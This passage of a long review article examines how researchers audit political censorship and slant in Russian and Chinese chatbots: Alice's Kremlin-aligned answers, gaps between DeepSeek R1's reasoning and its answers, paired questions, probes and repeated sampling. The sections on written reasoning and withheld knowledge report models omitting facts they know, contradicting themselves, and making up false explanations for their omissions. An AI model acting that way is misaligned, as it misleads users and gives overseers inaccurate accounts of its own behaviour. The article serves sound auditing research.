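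Samokhodskyi classified between 5% and 19% of the American chatbots' answers as false balance, which means presenting an established fact as one view among several. When asked who provoked the war, for example, Grok answered that it "depends on one's perspective". The American chatbots never endorsed the Kremlin's claims outright.

Seven questions is a very small test, and each answer changes a model's score by 14 percentage points. Still, Alice endorsed six of the seven Kremlin claims, while the American models endorsed none in 28 Russian-language answers, and that gap is too wide to attribute to chance. The test had no control. Every question was about a Kremlin claim, so the results are little evidence of how Alice treats other subjects, or whether it would repeat another government's claims about a different war.

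Samokhodskyi also recorded a video in which Alice is asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Alice wrote a correct answer, then replaced it with a refusal seconds later. This is good evidence of a filter that acts on finished answers, like the filters Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese services. Samokhodskyi calls it deliberate censorship. Someone presumably did set up the filter on purpose, but the video can't show whether an official demanded it or Yandex added it to protect itself.

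Noels and colleagues found the reverse language pattern, with YandexGPT refusing more in Russian than in English. The two tests used different Yandex products and very different questions, which may be enough to explain the difference. Or Yandex may have replaced refusals in Russian with approved answers. Officials had asked for something similar. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential Human Rights Council, complained that Alice and a rival assistant would not answer questions about Bucha or the status of Donetsk and Luhansk.

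Fadeyev's complaint shows that a refusal can displease the government it seems to protect. Crude filters also block the official narrative. In *Generic visuality of war?* (2025), Kandinsky, a Russian image generator, rejected 49% of prompts about the war, including some that described Russian forces as liberating Ukrainian cities.

For GigaChat, there is only an informal check. *Iva's Shortform* put 21 politically sensitive questions to the open-weight GigaChat 3, run without Sberbank's service. Claude wrote the questions and graded the answers. In Russian, GigaChat 3 refused three questions and slanted its answers to three others toward Russia. Alibaba's Qwen3, given 21 questions about China, slanted 19 answers toward the Communist Party in both English and Chinese. The GigaChat 3 results and the earlier GigaChat's canned refusals suggest that much of Sberbank's censorship comes from the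 service's filter and little from the model's parameters. But these results come from different generations of GigaChat, and nobody has compared the same version with and without the filter.

A model's Russian origin alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will answer. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) reports a similar result for open-weight models that developers had adapted for Russian or Ukrainian users. The training text, the languages a model covers and the form of the question affected the answers more than which community the model was meant for.

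The Russian government is trying to make a model's origin matter more. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) describes a new law that puts domestic models under state control. According to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026), the rules for AI now include Russia's "spiritual and moral values". Meduza also reports that on 2 December 2026 the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly, and that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models.

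## Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers

With some models, an auditor can look for omissions without the kind of consensus that Noels and colleagues used. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and DeepSeek lets users read this chain of thought. If the reasoning mentions arrests and the answer doesn't, the model did not leave them out for lack of information. The arrests are then only a possible omission, because any good answer leaves out most of the reasoning behind it.

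Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) based an audit on this idea in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a news organisation that preserves material censored in China. Each topic had at least one article the authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's own API to send R1 the request "Please comment on this social issue in China:" followed by each topic, all in Chinese. For comparison, they sent 20 ordinary topics with the same request minus the words "in China". Some were harmless, such as the 2023 Turing Award and "Florida Man", and others were political but foreign, including the US Capitol riot and internet censorship in Iran.

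They also sorted the 646 topics into 286 particular events and 360 longer-running issues, and into 12 subject groups.

### Two ways to measure the gap

The relevance score uses the words in the topic's own name:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

The invented topic "Wuhan lockdown food shortages" has four words. If R1's reasoning includes all four, but its answer mentions only the Wuhan lockdown and then praises the volunteers, the score is 2 ÷ 4 × 100 = 50. If the answer is about the nation's unity in hard times and contains none of the four words, the score is 0. Qiu and colleagues count every 0 as censorship. For a one-word topic such as "VPN", which is on their list, the score can only be 0 or 100.

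For the other test, they pasted R1's reasoning into DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. They then compared that reply with R1's actual answer using cosine similarity, which turns each text into a list of word weights and gives 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the texts share no words. Suppose V3's answer consists of "police" twice and "protest" once, while R1's consists of "police" twice and "stability" once. With every word weighted equally, the similarity is (2 × 2) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

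Qiu and colleagues weighted words by TF-IDF rather than equally. TF-IDF is meant to give more weight to words that distinguish one text from another, but the formula they print gives a word found in only one of the two texts a weight of log(2/2), which is zero. "Protest" and "stability" would not count, and the example would score as a perfect match. They also state that no weight is negative, but the printed formula can give negative weights, so they probably used a standard software version of TF-IDF instead. A common version gives unshared words about 1.4 times the weight of shared ones, which would lower the example's score to 0.67.

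Finally, they listed the words that appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. For each word, they counted the topics on which one model used it more than the other.

### What disappeared and what was added

DeepSeek's service blocked 12 topics. It returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four and nothing for the other eight. Because the reasoning was missing too, the likely cause is a filter like those Ablove and colleagues found in Chinese chatbots. On another 72 topics (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained at least one of the topic words but its answer contained none. Neither the blocking nor this omission occurred on any of the 20 ordinary topics.

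Zero scores were more common for events than for longer-running issues. They were most common for the legal system and citizens' grievances, politics and ideology, and history. Some of these groups are small. R1 or the service censored about a quarter of the history topics, or roughly five out of 19. Technology and the environment had no cases. According to Qiu and colleagues, most zero-scoring answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

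The similarity test produced a different ranking. R1's answers differed from V3's significantly more on Covid-19, social issues and rights, and the environment than on ordinary topics. The difference on law and politics, which had scored poorly on relevance, was not significantly larger than on ordinary topics. In history, every pair of answers was fairly similar.

The table shows some of the words that the two models used unequally. Each number is a count of topics.

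| Word | Kind of topic | R1's answer used it more | V3's answer used it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Issues | 84 | 220 |
| government | Issues | 29 | 77 |
| official | Issues | 3 | 18 |
| innovation | Issues | 49 | 17 |
| enhance | Issues | 55 | 23 |
| influence | Issues | 60 | 29 |
| influence | Events | 16 | 37 |
| media | Events | 6 | 25 |
| participation | Events | 5 | 19 |
| oversight | Events | 5 | 18 |
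| trigger | Events | 25 | 11 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that R1 suppresses references to transparency and accountability, and sometimes adds the language of propaganda. Their evidence for the propaganda is that "innovation", "enhance", "influence" and "face" (as in facing a challenge) are among the 500 most common words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weak evidence, because "China" and "government" are surely among those 500 too, and R1 used them less. They also treat "influence" as propaganda in answers about issues but as a suppressed word in answers about events. The omission of "oversight", "participation" and "media" fits political steering better, but the evidence for each word comes from about 30 topics or fewer. Qiu and colleagues also selected the words with the largest differences in use without testing how many differences that large would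 occur by chance.

### Other explanations for the gap

The relevance score counts words that were already in the question. A reasoning model often begins by restating the request, so finding the topic words in its reasoning does not show that it recalled any facts. The score mostly measures whether the answer stays on the subject, so R1 could score 100 by writing that there were no food shortages during the Wuhan lockdown.

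It also errs in the other direction. An answer about "supply difficulties in the closed city" would score 0 on the invented topic, even though it discusses that topic. A plain apology and refusal would also score 0. Qiu and colleagues do not report how many of the 72 answers were refusals, changed the subject or used other words for the topic. The 72 are therefore most useful as a list of answers for a person to read.

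The comparison with V3 has a more serious problem. Qiu and colleagues believed that DeepSeek's system hands R1's reasoning to the base model, which then writes the answer. But R1 writes both the reasoning and the answer, as one continuous text. V3 received the reasoning as a new message, apparently with no question attached. A chatbot that receives a page of analysis may well review it, and the most common words missing from R1's answers are ones a reviewer would use. "Comment" (the Chinese word also means "evaluate") is first on both lists, and "dimension" and "objective" are near the top. The list for events also includes "suggestion" and "improve". Qiu and colleagues interpret these absences as R1 avoiding evaluation and analysis. It seems more likely that V3 was often reviewing the reasoning, while R1 was answering the question.

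Running the same word count on the ordinary topics would help settle this. If "dimension" and "objective" are also missing from R1's answers about the Turing Award, political sensitivity isn't the reason. Qiu and colleagues publish word lists only for the sensitive topics.

V3 is also a poor standard for what a full answer should contain, because it comes from the same company. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports results from SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit that put 50 sensitive questions about China to several Chinese models. In Chinese, the original V3 fully answered only 52% of them. If V3 and R1 both leave out a fact, the similarity test counts this as agreement. This may have happened with history, where the relevance score showed frequent censorship but the two models' answers were similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a filter or bias in the base model had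 already led R1's reasoning away from the question on this topic.

Comparing a model's reasoning with its answer cannot detect a slant that is in both. In the test on Taiwan's sovereignty, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that R1 wrote in its reasoning that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times". The model gave no acceptable answer to any of the ten questions, in Chinese or English, but an auditor looking for facts that were in the reasoning and missing from the answer might have found nothing. Sometimes there is no reasoning to compare. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes a smaller version of R1 that ended its reasoning immediately and refused to answer.

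The ordinary topics are a weak control for two reasons. First, only the sensitive requests mention China, so we can't tell whether R1 is reacting to censored subjects or to any request for comment on "a social issue in China". Harmless Chinese topics, such as high-speed rail or school lunches, would have separated the two. Second, the sample of 20 is small. If R1 dropped the topic words from ordinary answers just as often as from sensitive ones, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing no cases in 20. The full range of scores gives stronger evidence of a difference (p = 0.001 for events and 0.029 for issues), but some of that difference could arise because names such as "Turing Award" are harder to reword than descriptive topics.

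### Later research on written reasoning

Gaps between a model's reasoning and its answer are also common on non-political questions. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a stolen answer key gives B. He searched the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer for words that would acknowledge the hint, such as "unauthorized" or "professor". Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

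The rate was 23.7% for R1, 92.5% for the later DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which often answered with a single letter. Keyword matching is crude, and some of Young's keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear in a long passage of reasoning by accident. Even so, an auditor who compared only the size of the gap in GPT-OSS and R1 could easily conclude that the American model was more censored. The gap is evidence of political steering only if it is larger on sensitive topics than on closely matched ordinary ones.

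Researchers have also asked whether the reasoning affects the answer at all. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into the reasoning of R1 and two Qwen models. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item almost always appeared in the answer. R1 normally included that item 99.7% of the time. When its reasoning began with a plausible excuse for avoiding the item, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, the rate fell to 43.6%. With an absurd excuse, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans, the rate fell to 26.4%.

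So what R1 writes in its reasoning can cause an omission, which suggests that auditors should search the reasoning for instructions as well as for missing facts. For example, R1's reasoning about Taiwan included the instruction "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". Asking the model to explain itself is much less useful. When Hao and colleagues asked R1 why it had left out the item, it acknowledged the plausible excuse in 35.3% of cases and the absurd one in 5.1%. Otherwise it usually made up another reason.

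The reasoning can also omit what drove the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that otherwise models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer. Commenting on a social issue requires no calculation, so the reasoning is probably less reliable as an explanation there. It can still show that the model was able to produce a fact, which is enough to identify candidate omissions. Other experiments test models' knowledge more directly.

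Some of the gap may also come from DeepSeek's service. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight chatbots 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and measured how far each one's answers differed from the others'. R1 on DeepSeek's own service stood out, while the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Neither stood out on 100 questions about American politics. This seems to conflict with Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1 kept its restrictions when they ran it privately. But they had selected prompts that R1 was known to censor, and a copy that slants only some answers might not stand out on average. Qiu and colleagues used only DeepSeek's API, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from the service.

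### Newer versions

An update that DeepSeek released in May 2025 made R1's censorship in Chinese much less subtle. In the SpeechMap.ai test, the original R1 gave complete answers to 30% of the questions in Chinese, while the updated model did so for 2%, or one question in 50. China Media Project found that the original had often withheld facts or avoided sensitive terms within a detailed answer, while the update replied with set statements such as "Tibet is an inalienable part of China". The update stayed relatively open in English. Readers can easily recognise set statements without seeing the model's reasoning, so comparing the reasoning with the final answer became less necessary for questions in Chinese.

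One anecdote shows the old pattern after that update. MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) describes an August 2025 exchange about a case in the city of Jiangyou. DeepSeek's chatbot first wrote that two people had been punished for "spreading fake information" and that censors had removed a hashtag, then left this out of its final response. The publisher is a conservative American campaign group, and a single exchange shows only that such omissions could still happen.

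The comparison can still be made on DeepSeek's current service. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the documentation for its V4 models, states that reasoning is on by default and that the API returns it separately from the answer. No published study appears to have repeated the test of the 646 topics on V4. The test would be harder to run on the leading closed American models because their developers do not make the full reasoning public, which is why Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiments. Open-weight models such as GPT-OSS could serve as the American comparison instead, provided the auditor first measures how much of their reasoning they leave out of their answers to ordinary questions.

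## Paired questions about Chinese and Western events, and tests of what the model knows

Pairing each Chinese event with a similar event elsewhere provides a closer control than the ordinary topics that Qiu and colleagues used. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) pairs 32 questions on subjects the Chinese government censors with 32 parallel questions on Western subjects. For example, it pairs the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, where National Guard soldiers killed four students during a protest.

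The questions have four levels of hostility. The mildest ask plainly what happened at Tiananmen Square, while the harshest are provocations, such as calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. The levels help show whether a model refuses because of the subject or the inflammatory wording. According to Frank, Chinese models refused some subjects even at the mildest level, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4, his Western comparison, refused only the provocative versions. Phi-4's refusals therefore look like ordinary caution. But no model refused more than four of the 16 questions it received in Chinese, so this distinction depends on only a few answers.

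Google's Gemini scored each answer for steering, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (fully adopts the Chinese government's narrative). Frank counted refusals separately and left them out of the averages. Human readers also sorted four models' Chinese answers into categories, including propaganda.

| Model | Developer | Steering score, China questions in Chinese | Refused, out of 16 | Propaganda, according to human readers |
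|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 5.00 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Alibaba | 5.00 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 4.83 | 4 | – |
| MiniCPM4.1 | OpenBMB | 4.38 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 4.33 | 1 | 94% |
| GLM-Z1 | Zhipu | 3.75 | 4 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 3.54 | 2 | 78% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 1.83 | 4 | 9% |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu | 1.08 | 3 | 0% |

Every model scored about 1 on the Western parallels. A model that gave the official narrative on Tiananmen could write a neutral history of Kent State, so general caution does not explain the steering. GLM-4, which comes from a Beijing company, scored 1.08 on the Chinese events, so the judge did not give high scores to every Chinese-language answer about China. Human readers rated 88% of GLM-4's answers accurate.

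The human readers ranked the four models in the same order as the judge. Two readers agreed well on which answers were propaganda (kappa 0.79), but less well on which were evasive (0.40). The readers' percentages appear to rest on only 16 different questions per model, because half of each model's 32 coded answers come from runs in which Frank had altered the model as a control.

The model listed as DeepSeek-R1 is probably one of the small distilled versions. Frank reports that its internal activity is 3,584 numbers wide, which is half the width of the full R1 and the same as a small Qwen model. If it was built on Qwen, part of its slant may come from Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

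### What the pairs control for

Soldiers killed hundreds of people in the Tiananmen crackdown and four at Kent State, so the two events differ in scale as well as country. Chinese censors also have little reason to remove text about an American shooting, so censored training text alone could produce the same contrast. The low scores on the Western parallels are less informative if the judge was looking for Chinese official rhetoric, because an answer about Ohio is unlikely to contain any.

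Liu and colleagues used requests for political help that are more closely matched, because only the setting changes. In English, the four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The four American models refused 22.9%, 0.0% and 0.3%, respectively.

So American models also treat China as a special case. One possible reason is the risk to the user, who could be arrested for organising a protest there. That would fit the American models' refusals, since across all three settings they refused 15.0% of requests to organise other people but only 0.5% of requests to express an opinion. It fits the Chinese models less well, because they refused 32.6% of requests to express an opinion, and 23.6% even when the opinion supported the government.

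These figures count only explicit refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, but deflections rose from 2% of political answers to 23%. Deflections included answers that sent the user to official channels and answers too heavily qualified to be much help. An auditor who counted only refusals would overestimate how helpful the models were in Chinese.

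### Refusal and steering in the Qwen series

Frank argues that steering has overtaken refusal as the main form of censorship, and his clearest example is Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-7B, released in September 2024, refused 6% of the Chinese questions and averaged 4.33 for steering. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 25% and averaged 4.83. The two Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, refused none and averaged 5.00. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore rate the newest models as the most open, even though they had the highest steering scores.

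The refusal rates correspond to one, four and zero refusals out of 16 questions. If a model's true refusal rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no refusals in 16 questions is (1 − *p*)^16. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 17%, so a model that refuses one question in six would still show no refusals about 5% of the time. A gap as large as four refusals to none would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to refuse. The zero also depends on how refusal is defined, because two of Qwen3.5-9B's 16 answers were short scripted statements that the judge labelled as similar to refusals.

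The steering scores are just as uncertain. All of them come from one judge, and Frank acknowledges that nobody compared the perfect scores with human ratings. People coded none of Qwen3.5's answers. Even if the scores are roughly right, they do not show that steering replaced refusal, because Qwen2.5 was already steering heavily in 2024. It answered 15 of the 16 questions, and human readers found propaganda in 94% of its coded answers.

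*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that refusals fell and state-aligned framing rose across four generations of Qwen's image-reading models. This makes the trend more plausible, though these models come from the same company.

### Results that changed between 8 questions and 32

Frank also screened 46 models from 28 developers through OpenRouter, first with eight pairs of questions and then with all 32. For each model, he subtracted the share of parallel questions it censored from the share of China questions it censored. The measure evidently includes more than outright refusals, because Qwen3-8B's gap of 74 points is far above its refusal rates of 12.5% in English and 25% in Chinese.

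| Model | Gap with 8 pairs | Gap with 32 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | +88 points | +9 points |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324 version) | +75 points | −3 points |
| MiniMax | +61 points | 0 points |
| Baidu ERNIE | −50 points | +74 points |

With eight pairs of questions, 14 models seemed to treat questions about China very differently from those about the West. With 32 pairs, only four of the 38 models that returned usable data had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Meituan's model (+21) and, unexpectedly, Amazon's Nova (+38). Another 29, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were within 10 points of zero. Eight models had at first seemed to censor the Western questions more than the Chinese ones, but that pattern disappeared with 32 pairs.

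Frank attributes the reversals to noise, since with eight questions one changed answer moves a rate by 12.5 points. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest reversals. If Kimi's true gap were 9 points, eight randomly chosen pairs would produce a gap of 88 points less than once in 1,000 tries. Probably either the first eight questions were not typical of the 32, or the models behaved differently between the two runs, which is possible because OpenRouter's hosts vary.

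An auditor therefore needs enough questions, and they need to represent the subject. For example, Kimi's gap nearly vanished in this screen, but a later version of Kimi did badly in the CEIAS experiment. The steering scores in the first table come from 16 Chinese questions, which is also few by this standard.

### The judge's false alarms

To check the judge, Frank had a person and several models classify the same 96 answers. Gemini labelled 45% of them as evading the question in the Chinese government's favour. The person labelled 16% that way, and Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled 32%.

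Gemini flagged 43 answers as evasive and the person flagged 15, with 14 in common. So Gemini missed only one of the evasive answers, but two-thirds of its flags were false alarms. The person judged about half of the false alarms to be partly factual and most of the rest to be either accurate or vague filler. Agreement between the two was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.33. They agreed almost completely on answers about Tiananmen but split on answers about the Uyghurs.

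Gemini flagged 29 of the 81 answers that the person did not consider evasive. At that rate, a model that never evaded a question would still appear to evade more than a third of them. The rate of false flags may be lower in ordinary audits, because two-thirds of the 96 answers came from models that Frank had altered internally, which can make answers vague or odd. He advises treating the steering scores as a ranking of models and not as exact measurements. That seems fair, since the human readers put four of the models in the same order.

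A comparison of two models can also be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes with one of them. Gemini would have more chances to wrongly flag an answer as slanted if a model writes incomplete but honest answers than if it writes full, accurate ones. The model with incomplete answers would then look more slanted for reasons unrelated to politics.

### Do the models know what they leave out?

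A model can leave out a fact because it never learned the fact or because post-training taught it not to mention it. The simplest way to tell these apart is to ask the same question in two languages. In English, GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu, answered all 32 questions about China accurately and in detail, including the provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused three or four of 16 questions (Frank gives both figures), on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. The model must have learned the facts in some form, so a lack of information is a poor explanation for the refusals.

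This test has two difficulties. A model may recall a fact better in the language in which it read it, so an accurate English answer does not prove that the model could have answered the same way in Chinese. The pattern is also not specific to Chinese models. Microsoft's Phi-4, which did not need a Chinese regulator's approval, refused nothing in English but refused three or four of the 16 questions in Chinese.

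### Probes and the controls they need

Researchers can also examine the internal activity of an open-weight model. As the model processes a question, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those numbers. For example, a researcher might record the numbers for 24 politically sensitive questions and 24 harmless ones, then train the probe to find a weighted sum that is high for the first group and low for the second. If training finds such a sum, the model's internal activity differs between the two groups.

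The probe will nearly always separate its two groups of training questions perfectly, whatever the groups are. Qwen3-8B represents each piece of text with 4,096 numbers per layer, so the probe has 4,096 weights to fit only 48 questions. In Frank's controls, a probe trained to separate questions about food from questions about technology reached 100% accuracy, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. Perfect accuracy on political training questions is therefore not evidence that a model has a special mechanism for censorship.

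The better test is to train the probe on all the sensitive subjects except one, then try it on the one left out. A probe that had only learned to recognise words about Tiananmen would fail on questions about Hong Kong. Frank's probes correctly classified between 87.5% and 100% of the questions on held-out subjects. This suggests that the models represent something that sensitive Chinese subjects have in common.

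Even so, a model could detect that a question concerns Chinese politics without knowing anything about the event. Detection also does not imply censorship. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, distinguished the sensitive questions internally but refused none in English and about one in 16 in Chinese. Frank concludes that its developer never trained it to act on the distinction. He bases that conclusion on refusals, the measure he criticises elsewhere, and his table of steering scores omits Yi.

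To test whether this internal signal affects what models write, Frank suppressed it and had people code the answers. Across the panel, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 (46.9%) to 17 (53.1%), and evasive answers fell from six to four. These changes are much more modest than Frank's conclusion that suppressing the signal removed the censorship and restored accurate answers in most of the models he tested. Some of the models were already fairly accurate, which limited how much they could improve.

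Frank analysed Qwen3-8B separately. After the intervention, it stopped refusing, but 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and only 1% were accurate. He interprets this as a sign that the model's sensitivity to the subject is entangled with its knowledge of it. The wrong answers therefore do not show that Qwen3-8B lacked the facts, since the intervention may have disrupted them.

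### Asking the same question ten times

Stronger evidence of withheld knowledge comes from a test that repeated each question without changing the model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used a model to write 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and the Uyghurs. They had Qwen3-32B answer each question five times, selected the 100 with the least accurate answers, and kept 90 of those for the main test. Their scoring favoured questions that produced false statements over ones that Qwen always refused to answer.

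The researchers also needed a standard for what the answers should contain. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and extracted individual facts from its answers. They kept a fact if it appeared at least three times and a second American model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it. This produced over 1,500 facts. Gemini then checked whether each tested answer mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. Like the consensus that Noels and colleagues used, this standard could reproduce the blind spots of American models.

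Each model answered every question ten times. The table shows the averages for single answers.

| Model | Refused | Contradicted at least one fact | Share of the facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (source of the facts) | 0.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.1% | 37.6% | 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 43.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0% | 43.8% | 25.4% |

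A single answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts on average. But for 69% of the facts, the model stated the fact correctly more often than it contradicted it across ten answers to the same question. When asked about Uyghur culture, for example, Qwen usually gave false answers but occasionally gave a truthful one. Because the question, language and model stayed the same, ignorance cannot explain why Qwen stated a fact in one answer and contradicted it in another, though it could still explain the facts that never appeared.

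Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so the 36.6% does not estimate how often it makes false statements about China. The three larger models mentioned fewer of the facts, which is more telling because nobody had chosen the questions for how badly those models answered them. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the May 2025 update of R1, and China Media Project had also found the update to be more heavily censored than the original.

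Qwen3.5-397B, the largest model of its generation, refused 19% of these questions. Alibaba had therefore not eliminated refusal from the whole generation, even though the two small Qwen3.5 models refused none of the questions they were asked. The rates are not directly comparable because the questions and their language differed.

Casademunt and colleagues decided against adding a distilled version of R1 built on Meta's Llama because it made false statements significantly less often than the original R1. They suggest this may be because the underlying Llama model is uncensored. If the small DeepSeek model with a steering score of 3.54 is built on Qwen, the two cases suggest that a distilled model's slant depends heavily on the model DeepSeek started from.

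### Can a censored model recognise its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues next tested whether Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that can also read images, could identify which of their own answers were untruthful. In one version, they gave the model one of its own answers as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. In another, they asked the model in the same conversation whether its last response had contained anything inaccurate or biased.

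They also trained a probe on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to Chinese politics. Both examples in a pair had the same answer, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but one set of instructions asked for accurate information and the other for false information. Applying this probe to answers about Tiananmen is a demanding version of the held-out test because its training data contained nothing about the subject.

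The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers that the method flags and the share of truthful answers that it passes. Guessing would score 50%. When Qwen3-32B judged its own answers as if they were another model's, it flagged 80.9% of the untruthful ones and passed 91.7% of the truthful ones, so its balanced accuracy was 86.3%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
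|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges its answer as if another model wrote it | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model says whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| Probe | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The censored models came fairly close to the American reference when they judged their own answers as if someone else had written them. Asking them to admit inaccuracies worked less well, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. R1 was similarly unreliable when Hao and colleagues asked it to explain its omissions.

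The good results suggest that the models have much of the relevant knowledge even when their answers contradict it. But a model might instead be recognising the stock phrases of official rhetoric and flagging any answer that contains them, without checking the answer's claims against facts. A test could separate the two explanations by giving the model accurate answers in official language and false ones in a neutral style.

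Liu and colleagues found a similar split between what models can recognise and what they do. They asked four Chinese models to classify requests by whether they would mobilise people. Three completed the task without refusing and correctly labelled 95.2% of the requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Yet when asked to help with such requests in English, the four models had refused 42% of them. Mistaking criticism for organising a protest therefore does not explain the refusals.

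More elaborate probes do even better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested four probe designs on newer models using the 90 questions. On every model except the smallest, all four reached an AUC of at least 98%, meaning a false answer scored higher than a truthful one in at least 98% of possible pairings. They also found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods than smaller ones, so the steering scores of the 4B and 9B models may not represent the rest of the series.

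Both studies tested detection on clear-cut answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept an answer only if a judge scored it above 90 or below 10 out of 100 for containing a falsehood. Casademunt and colleagues dropped answers on which their measures disagreed, such as one that mentioned most of the facts but contradicted one of them. In either study, an answer that reported the facts correctly but in the government's preferred terms could count as truthful, so a detector that classified it as truthful would have made no error.

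## Scoring how models describe politically sensitive photographs

Scoring accuracy and framing separately can reveal a slanted answer whose facts are correct. Yang and colleagues did this in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, an August 2026 study of vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In most of their requests, they asked the model only to describe a photograph, so any political judgment in its answer was unrequested.

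The core set has 200 photographs on ten topics, including Tibet, Xinjiang, Taiwan, protest and the Party's leaders. Two people marked 155 of them as highly sensitive and 45 as less sensitive. The nine models are all small and open-weight. Seven are Chinese: four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, plus GLM-4.6V-Flash, InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V 2.6. The other two are Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 3.2.

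Each model did four kinds of task, in Chinese and in English, three times each:

- It described each of the 200 core photographs.
- It described photographs of 52 sensitive people, events and other subjects.
- It answered "Please tell me about" followed by the name of each of those 52 subjects, with no photograph.
- It described 14 images in seven versions each, from the original to a bare silhouette.

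The core photographs alone produced 200 × 9 × 2 × 3 = 10,800 answers, and the four tasks together produced 21,708.

### Six scores for each answer

Yang and colleagues listed the expected facts for each photograph in advance. For "Tank Man", taken in June 1989, the facts include that a lone civilian is halting a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing, and that the army had crushed the Tiananmen protests the day before. Using a list like this avoids the blind spots of the model consensus that Noels and colleagues used.

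The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, received the list, the photograph, the request and the answer. It gave five scores, and a program counted the sixth:

- **Refusal:** whether the model gave no substantive answer.
- **Information integrity:** whether the answer conveys all the expected facts and contains no factual errors.
- **Visual grounding:** whether the people, positions and actions it describes match the picture.
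- **State-aligned framing:** whether it systematically favours the official narrative.
- **Language:** whether it is in the language of the request, because switching language can be a way to evade a question.
- **Length:** the number of characters.

The separate scores matter because an auditor who checks only the description of a picture can miss slant elsewhere in the answer. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, accurately described the placards at a march in memory of Tibetans who had set themselves on fire in about 900 characters, then added that the "Dalai clique" had incited the suicides.

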